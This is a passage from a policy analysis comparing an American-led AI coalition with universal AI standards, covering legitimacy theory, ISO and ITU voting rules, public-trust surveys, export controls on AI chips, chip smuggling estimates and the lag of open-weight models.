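Every group in the table includes both democracies and autocracies. Even the Paris Call, the closest to a group of liberal democracies, has Bahrain among its nine governments. None of the groups includes both the United States and China, although both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

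Smaller states see less need to choose. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the call and the San Francisco Declaration. Days after the declaration, the Australian and Singaporean prime ministers met Chinese leaders. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. A government can belong to several groups as long as none requires it to leave the others. Amodei's coalition would require exclusivity, at least on chips, and some of Washington's current partners might then decide they had more to lose by giving up ties with China.

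### When the leader withdraws access

The value of membership also depends on whether the leader keeps supplying what it promised. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how abruptly access can end. According to The National, the order barred all foreigners from using the models, even those living in America. On its face, that included users such as a British hospital or a Japanese ministry. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

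The reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards gave the government a reason allies could understand. Later that month, Helberg said Washington was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models so that "friends and partners around the world" would not be attacked. A State Department representative saw no conflict between spreading American technology and protecting it, and said Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding".

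Partners may have understood the agreement differently when they signed. The order did not exempt them, so a founding member of Pax Silica lost access to the models at the same time as a country that had never joined. If the danger was a flaw in the safeguards, exempting allies would have been hard to justify, because a criminal in an allied country could exploit the flaw too. The government could have exempted approved users, such as hospitals and ministries, but only if it had listed them beforehand.

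Allies also had to consider the quarrel between the White House and Anthropic. After the company refused to remove protections from its technology, Trump had called it "radical left" and "woke" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Even if the quarrel played no part in the June order, a foreign government that builds its services on an American model is exposed to disputes it has no say in.

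The worked example can include this risk. Suppose the state without frontier AI has come to rely on the club's models, so that a cut-off would destroy the 10 units of benefit and do 15 units of damage as well. If *q* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, access is worth on average

10(1 − *q*) − 15*q* = 10 − 25*q*.

With the same penalty of 3 and cost of 4, the state gains from joining only if *q*, the risk of a cut-off, is below 36%. At 20%, access is worth 5 on average and the state joins, but at 40% access is worth nothing and it stays out. If the state relied on the models more heavily, so that a cut-off did 40 units of damage, it would stay out at any risk above 18%. The members that rely most on the models therefore most need a guarantee that they won't be cut off.

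The European Commission and several allied governments signed the Pax Silica declaration within two weeks of the June order. The simplest explanation is that they were joining a supply-chain group that had never promised them models and required little of them. Since then, they have worked harder to reduce their dependence on American technology. At a Paris conference in early December, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that over the past year Europe had seen "the United States and China restrict access to advanced technologies". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that she wanted to direct investment to the areas where dependency is most dangerous. She did not name the June order, and may have been thinking as much about American chip rules and Chinese limits on minerals. Still, it is striking that the head of an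 allied institution named the United States alongside China.

At the same conference, eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mistral and Siemens, pledged to work together on AI projects. ASML and Mistral plan to build computing capacity in Europe for frontier models. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* attributes much of this turn towards "digital sovereignty" to the fear that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. It advises Washington to build systems from both American and allied parts instead of selling allies a purely American package.

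Some members would have protection because they and the United States could hurt each other. An American government would hesitate to cut off the Netherlands if it risked losing access to ASML's machines. Kenya has no such leverage. Smaller members like it would need a legal promise, such as a notice period or a requirement that an independent panel approve any cut-off. Amodei's plan has no central body that could hold the United States to such a promise.

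Open-weight models offer another kind of insurance against being cut off, because their developers can't withdraw them. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, recommends that poorer countries adapt such models to their own languages, health systems and farms, and share regional computing centres. He points to leading Chinese models and to Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its data and training methods as well as its weights. But open weights also make the club less attractive. If a free model gave the state in the example 6 of the 10 units it gets from the club, its net gain from joining would fall from 9 to 3.

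### A small club whose rules spread

Bank regulation shows that countries outside a club can adopt its rules. The central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich economies, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank disrupted payments abroad. Its original members came from 12 countries: Japan, the United States, Canada and nine in Western Europe. The committee has no legal power, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of its 1988 rule that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

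The United States and Britain had moved first, announcing a joint capital standard in January 1987. Japanese banks, by then among the largest in the world, had reason to fear they would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. The wider agreement came the following year.

Countries outside the committee adopted its rules for similar reasons. Supervisors in the main financial centres could refuse a licence to a foreign bank if they distrusted its home regulator. Investors used the Basel ratio to compare banks. From 1999, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank examined countries' banking supervision against the committee's principles, which gave governments that needed loans or foreign capital another reason to follow them.

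For a long time, those countries could comment on drafts but had no vote. China, India and Brazil got seats only in 2009, after a financial crisis that began in the founders' banks. The committee now has members from 28 jurisdictions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, has a similar history. The G7 set up its forerunner in 1999, and the G20 expanded its membership ten years later. The board now has about two dozen member countries, while some 70 others can discuss its work in regional groups but don't take part in its decisions. Large economies thus waited about 20 years for a share in making the rules, and most countries still don't have one.

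Stauffacher thinks AI regulation should follow the approach the two bodies took after the crisis, when they wrote extra rules only for banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left the rest of banking to national regulators. He would make international AI rules binding only for models that took at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations to train and were also far more capable than earlier ones. These rules would cover loss of control and biological, cyber or military misuse. For other models, countries would cooperate on tests voluntarily and otherwise regulate as they liked. He argues that rivals could negotiate such rules because the rules depend on what a model can do rather than who built it.

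He writes that "the world agreed" on the banking rules, which makes them sound more universal than they were, since fewer than 30 jurisdictions drafted them. He is more realistic about what wide support requires. He thinks most states will reject binding rules if the countries that already have frontier AI seem to be keeping others from getting it, so the same agreement must give the others access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology, but many countries in the Global South feel they never got what they were owed.

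The Basel Committee started as a small group and still set banking rules for the world, a precedent Amodei could cite for the coalition. However, its founders included the home countries of nearly all the large international banks, so no big rival outside could undercut them. The United States and Britain also used the threat of exclusion to bring Japan in, whereas the coalition's chip controls are meant to keep China behind. The closest AI equivalent would be a small club that included both the United States and China. Even that club would find it harder to spread its rules, because an ambitious bank needs branches abroad, while a Chinese developer has a large market at home and can publish its weights without a foreign regulator's permission.

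### Three membership plans from 2024

By August 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had created AI safety institutes, government bodies with the technical staff to study and test advanced models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered a similar choice before the present rivalry of forums began. It compared three groups in which these institutes might write standards for frontier AI, and rated each for speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

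The narrowest group was the ten countries and the EU that had signed a declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It rated high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and seemed the best place to agree on safety thresholds because its members had similar values and a similar appetite for risk. A group built around the United States and China rated high on expertise and medium on speed and legitimacy. It suited standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. The global option, based on the membership of the ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42, rated high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. The paper recommended using all three together, with the institutes keeping the work consistent.

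The Seoul group came closest to being built as planned. In November 2024, institutes or equivalent offices from Kenya and nine of the group's eleven signatories launched an international network in San Francisco. They have since tested models together, and now focus on measurement and evaluation. They have not produced the thresholds, and neither did the Paris Call two years later.

The United States and China never formed a standards group. Their first formal arrangement does cover incidents, much as the paper had suggested, but senior officials handle it rather than the institutes. The global option needed no new body because SC 42 already existed. The paper's example of a suitable project for SC 42 was shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That was an odd choice for a standards committee, since NIST, the American standards agency, had just listed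 interpretability among the subjects that needed more basic research before standardization.

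## Who writes the rules and who must accept them

The 2024 paper on safety institutes rated the group with the widest membership highest for legitimacy. A government might accept a body's rules because of its wide membership, but also because the body decides fairly or because the rules work. The coalition and the universal standard rely on different reasons.

### Four grounds for the right to rule

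*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines the right to rule in two parts. The people who run an institution must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and those subject to the rules must have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the merits of each rule. For example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even one that seems pointless. Similarly, Kenya's regulator might think an international limit on dangerous frontier AI models is slightly too lax. If the limit were legitimate, the regulator would still have reason to apply it because of who had set it and how.

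This standard is lower than full justice. States disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only institutions they thought perfectly just, they would support almost none.

The dispute over AI involves four grounds for the right to rule: the consent of states, a voice for the people affected, a fair procedure and good results. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, sorts such arguments using Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people". Consent and voice fall under *input legitimacy*, which comes from decisions that express what the people bound by them want. Good results fall under *output legitimacy*, which comes from decisions that serve those people's common interest by solving problems they couldn't solve alone. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds *throughput*, which covers whether the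 procedure is fair, including whether officials answer for their decisions, work in the open and consult the public. These aims can conflict, and Scharpf warns that a search for consensus may prevent any effective solution.

Buchanan and Keohane combine all four. They presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. It must also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that states couldn't otherwise get, and keep to its own procedures and goals. Outsiders need enough information to check whether it meets these conditions, and a way to challenge whom it answers to.

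### Elected governments and the people they don't represent

A coalition of democracies can claim that its member governments speak for their peoples, because voters can remove them. Buchanan and Keohane's account supports this claim more than Ryan allows. They argue that a government with no right to rule its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. If they are right, the coalition would begin with the consent that matters most, that of its members' citizens, and the absence of dictatorships would not count against it.

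However, an elected government answers only to its own voters. Scharpf describes how the German central bank's interest rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the people who set them. Frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale. If American testers approve a model that criminals then use against hospitals in Lagos, the patients can't vote against the government responsible. By V-Dem's count, nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, so even a coalition of every democracy would leave out most of those exposed to the risk. Buchanan and Keohane add that democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other states. An institution that answers only to them could therefore hurt the world's poorest people.

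The coalition's supporters have a good reply about safety rules, which would bind only companies in member states. A stricter test in California does no wrong to anyone in Nigeria. The reply doesn't work for chip controls, which are meant to put outsiders at a disadvantage.

Supporters could also say that outsiders are free to consent by joining. But consent gives a right to rule only if it is substantially voluntary, and Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent is voluntary when staying out would hurt it badly, as with the World Trade Organization. The more harshly an AI coalition penalized states for staying out, the weaker the evidence would be that those that joined accepted its authority.

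The coalition would give up less by letting outsiders comment on its rules than by letting them vote. It could publish draft rules, invite comments from any country and explain why it rejected any of them. However, Amodei's plan has no central body to receive such comments. Its closest real counterparts are also not made up only of elected governments.

### Authoritarian governments and rules on surveillance

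A universal regime would let every state take part on equal terms, so authoritarian governments would get a say over rules on surveillance and repression. Giving such a government a seat doesn't give its citizens a voice, and the government may use the seat against them. Buchanan and Keohane reject the rule that an institution is legitimate only if all states consent, because it would hand a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They cite the UN's old Human Rights Commission, which lost its reputation because its members included notorious abusers of human rights. Libya chaired the commission in 2003.

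Governments could disagree about what "safety" means in AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's rules treat model safety mainly as the security of the regime. One safety benchmark, from a think tank under a Chinese ministry, includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers topics such as territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. On such a test, an honest answer about Taiwan could count as a safety failure. If an international standard copied this category, every country that adopted the standard would also adopt some Chinese censorship.

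Surveillance technology provides another precedent. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a standard proposed by Chinese companies can affect how police in those countries watch people.

Supporters of universal rules can answer by keeping the rules narrow. China and the United States both have reason to fear an engineered pathogen or an AI agent that nobody can stop, and testers can look for either danger without deciding what citizens may say about their government. The Paris Call already limits its common evaluations to roughly these dangers. But governments could stretch some of the terms, for example by calling a dissident's encryption software a cyber threat and asking other countries to report it as an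 incident. The standard would need to define such terms tightly, and it would still have to meet Buchanan and Keohane's condition on human rights, however many states had voted for it.

A democracy could also decline to adopt a bad standard. That would protect its own citizens, but not people whose government welcomes international approval for its surveillance cameras.

China would still promote its rules if the United States stayed out of international forums. Wong and Fedasiuk think the spread of those rules would harm American companies, so they want Washington to take part. A universal body therefore looks safest when it writes methods for testing a few shared dangers, and much less safe if it takes on content or policing.

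### Voting in ISO and the ITU

Whether equal participation gives countries any influence depends on the voting procedure. In ISO, each country has one national standards body with one vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft passes by 30 votes to 10 but fails by 29 to 11, even though 29 is more than two-thirds of 40. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, and in this example either would need ten other members to vote with it to block the draft.

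In the ITU, by contrast, companies and universities can join the standards work and help with the drafting, but only member states can vote. Most technical texts pass without a vote if a four-week comment period brings no serious objections. Texts with regulatory or policy implications go to governments, and a single state can block one by opposing it at the final meeting. A limit on what frontier models may do would surely have such implications. The veto that Buchanan and Keohane warn about therefore already exists in the ITU, and a contested test for dangerous models would have a better chance of being adopted in ISO.

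A working group settles most of the wording of an ISO standard before the vote. National standards bodies nominate the group's experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. The American body, ANSI, is a private nonprofit, while China's is a government agency. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the AI subcommittee, SC 42, so it helps organise the work but gets no extra vote.

Taking part in standard-setting is expensive mainly because of the staff time it requires. A standard that takes three years to draft requires experts who can follow it throughout. The ITU's fee for full company membership, about 32,000 Swiss francs a year, is trivial for Google and much less than an engineer's salary, although it could deter a patients' group in Nairobi. A ministry in a poor country that employs three AI specialists is unlikely to spare one to debate how many attempts a tester should get, so the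 country may have an equal vote on the standard but nobody available to help write it.

Company employees often hold the majority on the committees that write standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. It found that 55% of the 143 members represented companies or consultancies. A headcount doesn't show who won the arguments, and company engineers may know the most about the systems. Still, the AI Act gives a legal advantage to companies that follow such standards, so the industry is helping to set the criteria for its own legal compliance.

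### The criticism of an industry-funded American body

Company influence would be more direct in the standards body that Hassabis proposed, because AI companies would provide most of its budget. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the same arrangement has worked on Wall Street, where brokerage firms fund their regulator, FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring those firms over the investors it should protect. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules properly.

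FINRA can label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year it did not apply the label to any firm, though SLCG, a consulting firm that advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's clients sue brokerages, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it based its count on public records of complaints and disciplinary cases. An AI body would face a harder version of this problem, because a handful of companies would pay for it and each could notice at once if a test delayed its product.

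Yoshua Bengio's main objection was that the body Hassabis proposed would start with voluntary reviews. He understood the pragmatic reasons for this but wanted a precise plan for making the reviews mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

The body could still gain authority abroad through good results. Kahn notes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on US Food and Drug Administration decisions, although their governments have no vote in the agency. This kind of authority, known as output legitimacy, lasts only while foreigners trust American testers to be competent and independent. Recent events at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would not reassure them. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July after about three months.

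On 1 July, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed that the G7 accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and the results are enforceable. It describes technical standards as "typically industry controlled" and warns that a process limited to technical issues would solve the companies' problem of inconsistent national rules while letting governments appear to act. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, but the proposal would constrain both.

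Brookings takes its precedents for enforcement from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, can blacklist countries that fail to meet its standards against money laundering, and national regulators enforce the Basel rules on bank capital. Brookings wants similar enforcement of standards for how AI companies behave, including whether they give other developers fair access to computing power and submit to audits of their conduct.

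Both conditions would improve on a body run by the companies alone, but they would do less for people outside the G7. Most countries that follow the Basel rules had no part in writing them, and an American consumer group with a seat wouldn't represent anyone in Indonesia. Brookings also concentrates on competition and innovation, so its standards would need a separate section on biological weapons or loss of control to address the dangers the G7 executives were discussing.

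Neither the coalition nor the universal standard has a record of keeping dangerous AI models off the market, so neither can yet be justified by its results. Until one has such a record, the case for each must rest mainly on the consent of those it governs, their say in the rules, and the procedures it follows.

### What other governments want

Governments outside both camps most clearly want a part in drafting the rules. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, cites a 2022 African Union declaration that Africans should set out their own philosophy, ethics and policies for AI. In 2024 the Union asked for global mechanisms that "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". The Southeast Asian group ASEAN works with Washington on compatible standards, with Beijing on China's governance initiative and with Delhi on infrastructure and skills, but has not adopted any of their models.

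In July 2025, Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia joined the rest of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in a statement from Rio de Janeiro that put the UN at the centre of global AI governance. China and Russia also belong to BRICS, so the statement doesn't show what the other members would have written without them. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration.

In The Indian Express' *Don’t wait for consensus on AI governance*, an Indian lawyer and digital rights researcher argues that India should help draft the rules. India doesn't lead in making frontier models but uses them widely, so the writer sees a direct interest in safeguards and a claim to help write them. The writer recommends backing the Norwegian-Finnish call, which 28 countries had endorsed when the column was written. The writer also criticises the White House accord for leaving too much to companies,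 and doubts that China's World AI Cooperation Organization will spread far beyond the Global South. The Indian government has not adopted these views.

Wider participation would probably change what a standard covers as well as how it is worded. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and found shared priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, and help for workers. Many governments might therefore see a standard that covered only frontier risks as serving someone else's priorities.

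### Whom the public trusts

Whether people see a rule-maker as legitimate is easier to measure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey from early 2025 of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States. Pew asked how much people trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The median share across countries with some or a lot of trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The table gives the results for eight countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

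| Country | Trust the US | Trust China | Trust the EU | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 62% | 61% | 58% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 72% | 46% |
| South Africa | 50% | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| India | 64% | 27% | 44% | 89% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 58% | 74% |
| Argentina | 35% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Brazil | 35% | 32% | 26% | 36% |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 35% | 50% |

Kenyans and Nigerians trust both powers, while most people in the three Latin American countries trust neither. A bigger problem for an American-led coalition is low trust among the allies it would start with. The share of people who trusted the United States to regulate AI was only 21% in France, 33% in Germany and Canada, 37% in Britain and 41% in Japan. South Korea, at 58%, was an exception. Pew did this survey more than a year before the US government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models.

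These answers partly reflect people's feelings about the countries in general. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that in Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Nearly half of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. Pew didn't ask about the UN, so its results can't show whether people would trust a universal body more than either power.

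*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each affected the choice.

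Survey respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Making a proposal international had only about a quarter of that effect, and the preference for international rules was clearest in questions about warfare. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. An "international" proposal could mean a UN agency or an alliance of democracies, so the results support cooperation but don't favour either model.

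Other surveys suggest why the two leading powers are less keen. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in both countries, which found that people trusted their own government most and the rival government least. But those who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation had more trust even in the rival.

Americans are more open to sharing control than their government is. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 49% preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its own path. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable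 AI systems. The most popular single answer was "none of the above", but among people who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, even though 72% of the whole sample had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten.

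## Which developers each model can reach

A regime accepted as legitimate still needs a way to make developers comply. A coalition can withhold chips, computing power and models, which gives it some leverage over developers in countries that never joined. Developers can ignore a universal standard until states write it into law or buyers insist on it. Neither a coalition nor a standard can recall a model once its weights are public. Many of the best downloadable models come from China, where American chip controls have slowed developers but not stopped them.

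### Six levers

| Lever | How it works | Who can use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suppliers need a government licence to sell advanced chips or chipmaking machines abroad | The few states where the suppliers are based | Smuggled chips, and chips that other countries make |
| Access to models and cloud computing | A developer or data centre refuses a customer, or a government orders it to | States where the leading developers and cloud companies are based | Downloaded models, and the customer's own data centres |
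| Market access | A regulator keeps out models that fail a test | Any state, though a large market has more effect | Developers that don't need the market |
| Procurement | A government won't buy products that use untested or distrusted models | Any state | Companies that don't sell to governments |
| Liability | Courts make a developer pay for the harm its model causes | Any state whose courts can reach the developer's money | Developers with no assets there, and harm that nobody can trace |
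| Insurance | Insurers refuse cover, or charge more for it, without a test report | Insurers and their customers | Developers that go without insurance |

Export controls and control over cloud computing suit a coalition because there are few main suppliers and nearly all of them must take part for the controls to work. Any state can influence developers through its market, budget and courts. A universal standard can be enforced this way one country at a time, as each legislature makes compliance a condition of selling a model, winning a government contract or defending a lawsuit, and insurers can require compliance without waiting for a law.

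American controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Until November 2026, however, they restricted where chips could go but not who could use them. A Malaysian data centre could hold Nvidia's best chips "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", the investor Stephen Wu wrote in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

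On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. A licence is also required for chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is very low for frontier training, where a single data centre can hold more than 200,000 chips.

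Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States only a day earlier. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which is the kind of penalty that economists' club models rely on.

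The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to its controls, and it had lobbied for a law giving it that authority, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim a lawyer mocks in The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

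Control over market access is the strongest lever available to every state. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with European customers has to take these powers seriously, but one that earns nothing in Europe and gives its weights away does not. Liability is slower, because someone must first be harmed, trace the harm to a model and find a court that can make the developer pay. A published standard would help the court decide whether the developer had taken enough care.

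States that adopt the same test may still apply it to different models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define which general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea include a numerical threshold. The others use a written description of the model or the kind of content it produces. A developer might therefore have to put a model through the test in South Korea but not in Singapore.

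### A dangerous model from outside the coalition

Suppose a company outside the coalition has trained a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The model would fail a biological-risk test, and the company plans to release the weights in a month.

Someone has to find out in time that a developer is training a dangerous model. The coalition may have some clues, because its chipmakers know where they sent their best chips and its cloud companies know who rents thousands of them for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry of advanced chips that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If the developer used smuggled chips in its own data centre, the coalition would have to depend on its intelligence agencies. Even good information about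 chips would show only that a large training run had taken place, not that the model could explain how to make a pathogen.

Under a universal standard, the company would discover the danger if it ran the published test. Its government would learn the result only if it had adopted the standard and required companies to report. Foreign governments would depend on that government to warn them.

Until the release, nobody can test the model without the company's consent or an order from its government. The coalition's testers would have no right to test it, however skilled they were. The standard does better, because a laboratory in the company's own country could follow the common procedure and regulators elsewhere would know what the result meant. They would still have to trust the laboratory, which might be lenient with a company that its government wanted to succeed. After the release, anyone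 can test or misuse the model.

The company's government also decides whether the model can be released. Coalition members can ban the model from their own markets, as can any state that has written the standard into law, but they cannot forbid its release. A home government that has adopted a binding limit on risk should block a model that exceeds it, but one that has adopted only the test method may allow the release even if it knows how dangerous the model is.

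If the company refuses to hold the model back, the coalition can cut off its chips, shut it out of foreign data centres and cancel its access to American models. It can also threaten the company's whole country with the same measures. A small country that buys all its advanced chips from coalition members would probably give in. Under the standard, the company might lose customers and insurance, or pay a fine if its government has made the standard law. If the government takes the company's side, the standard can't stop the release.

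A Chinese company is harder to threaten because the coalition already denies it the best chips. The coalition could instead offer to restore access. Belfield proposes such a bargain, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips if an international agency had certified its safety rules, and would lose access if it broke them. Current American controls keep the best chips from China no matter how carefully it regulates its developers, so they give Beijing no reason to stop the release.

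Beijing may still want to stop the weights from being released, for its own people's safety. It is already considering limits on foreign access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If the weights are released, governments would have to rely on other defences, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders.

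### How far chip controls reach

The strength of the coalition's threats depends on how well it controls the supply of chips. Belfield finds that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on between one and three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments acting together could control the supply. Advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so strict controls on them need not disturb much other trade.

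Belfield also argues that countries can't easily stockpile these chips because each generation is soon out of date. The market in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this, since servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip have tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

China's own chips are still far behind Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Huawei is improving, and expects its next AI chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. But The Korea Times reported that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips where they can, partly because training on Chinese chips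 can take more time and engineering. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot, one of the best Chinese developers, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had also brought China computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch, a research group, combined one estimate based on chips missing from legal supply chains with another based on sales in China's grey market. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The rest depends largely on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect only about a quarter.

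ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total higher, at about 2.7 or 2.8 million H100s depending on the method. The 2.7 million figure includes an estimate of what Chinese companies use through Western cloud services. With either total, Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips would be about a quarter of China's compute rather than a third.

Estimates of the scale of the smuggling differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that restricted hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China, which could mean as many as 1.5 million chips (Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*). The nonprofit C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asia in trade records for 2022 to 2025, but it counted only shipments whose records named the chip (Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted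 Nvidia AI chips are sold*). The gaps in such records can be large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

Nvidia dismisses the smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" and, citing recent court cases, puts it at less than half of one percent of controlled products. But those cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch's central estimate of the smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI total, but that is a lot compared with China's small legal supply.

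Enforcement has been weak. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of fooling inspectors with dummy servers and using a hairdryer to remove labels. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have an interest in making the sale. The November rule on rented computing may close the largest legal route, but it could make smuggling more profitable.

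The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. It is hard to say how many months this has set them back, because they are also short of capital. They have still built models that American companies want to use.

### Models that anyone can download

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the tests. Epoch AI found an average gap of three months on its general capability index. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The larger gap is probably more accurate, because developers can train models for public tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months.

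A gap of eight to ten months gives governments some time to prepare. If an American model gained a dangerous capability in January, its developer could keep the model behind safeguards, but by autumn a downloadable model might have the same capability. This estimate is rough because the averages come from general tests, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

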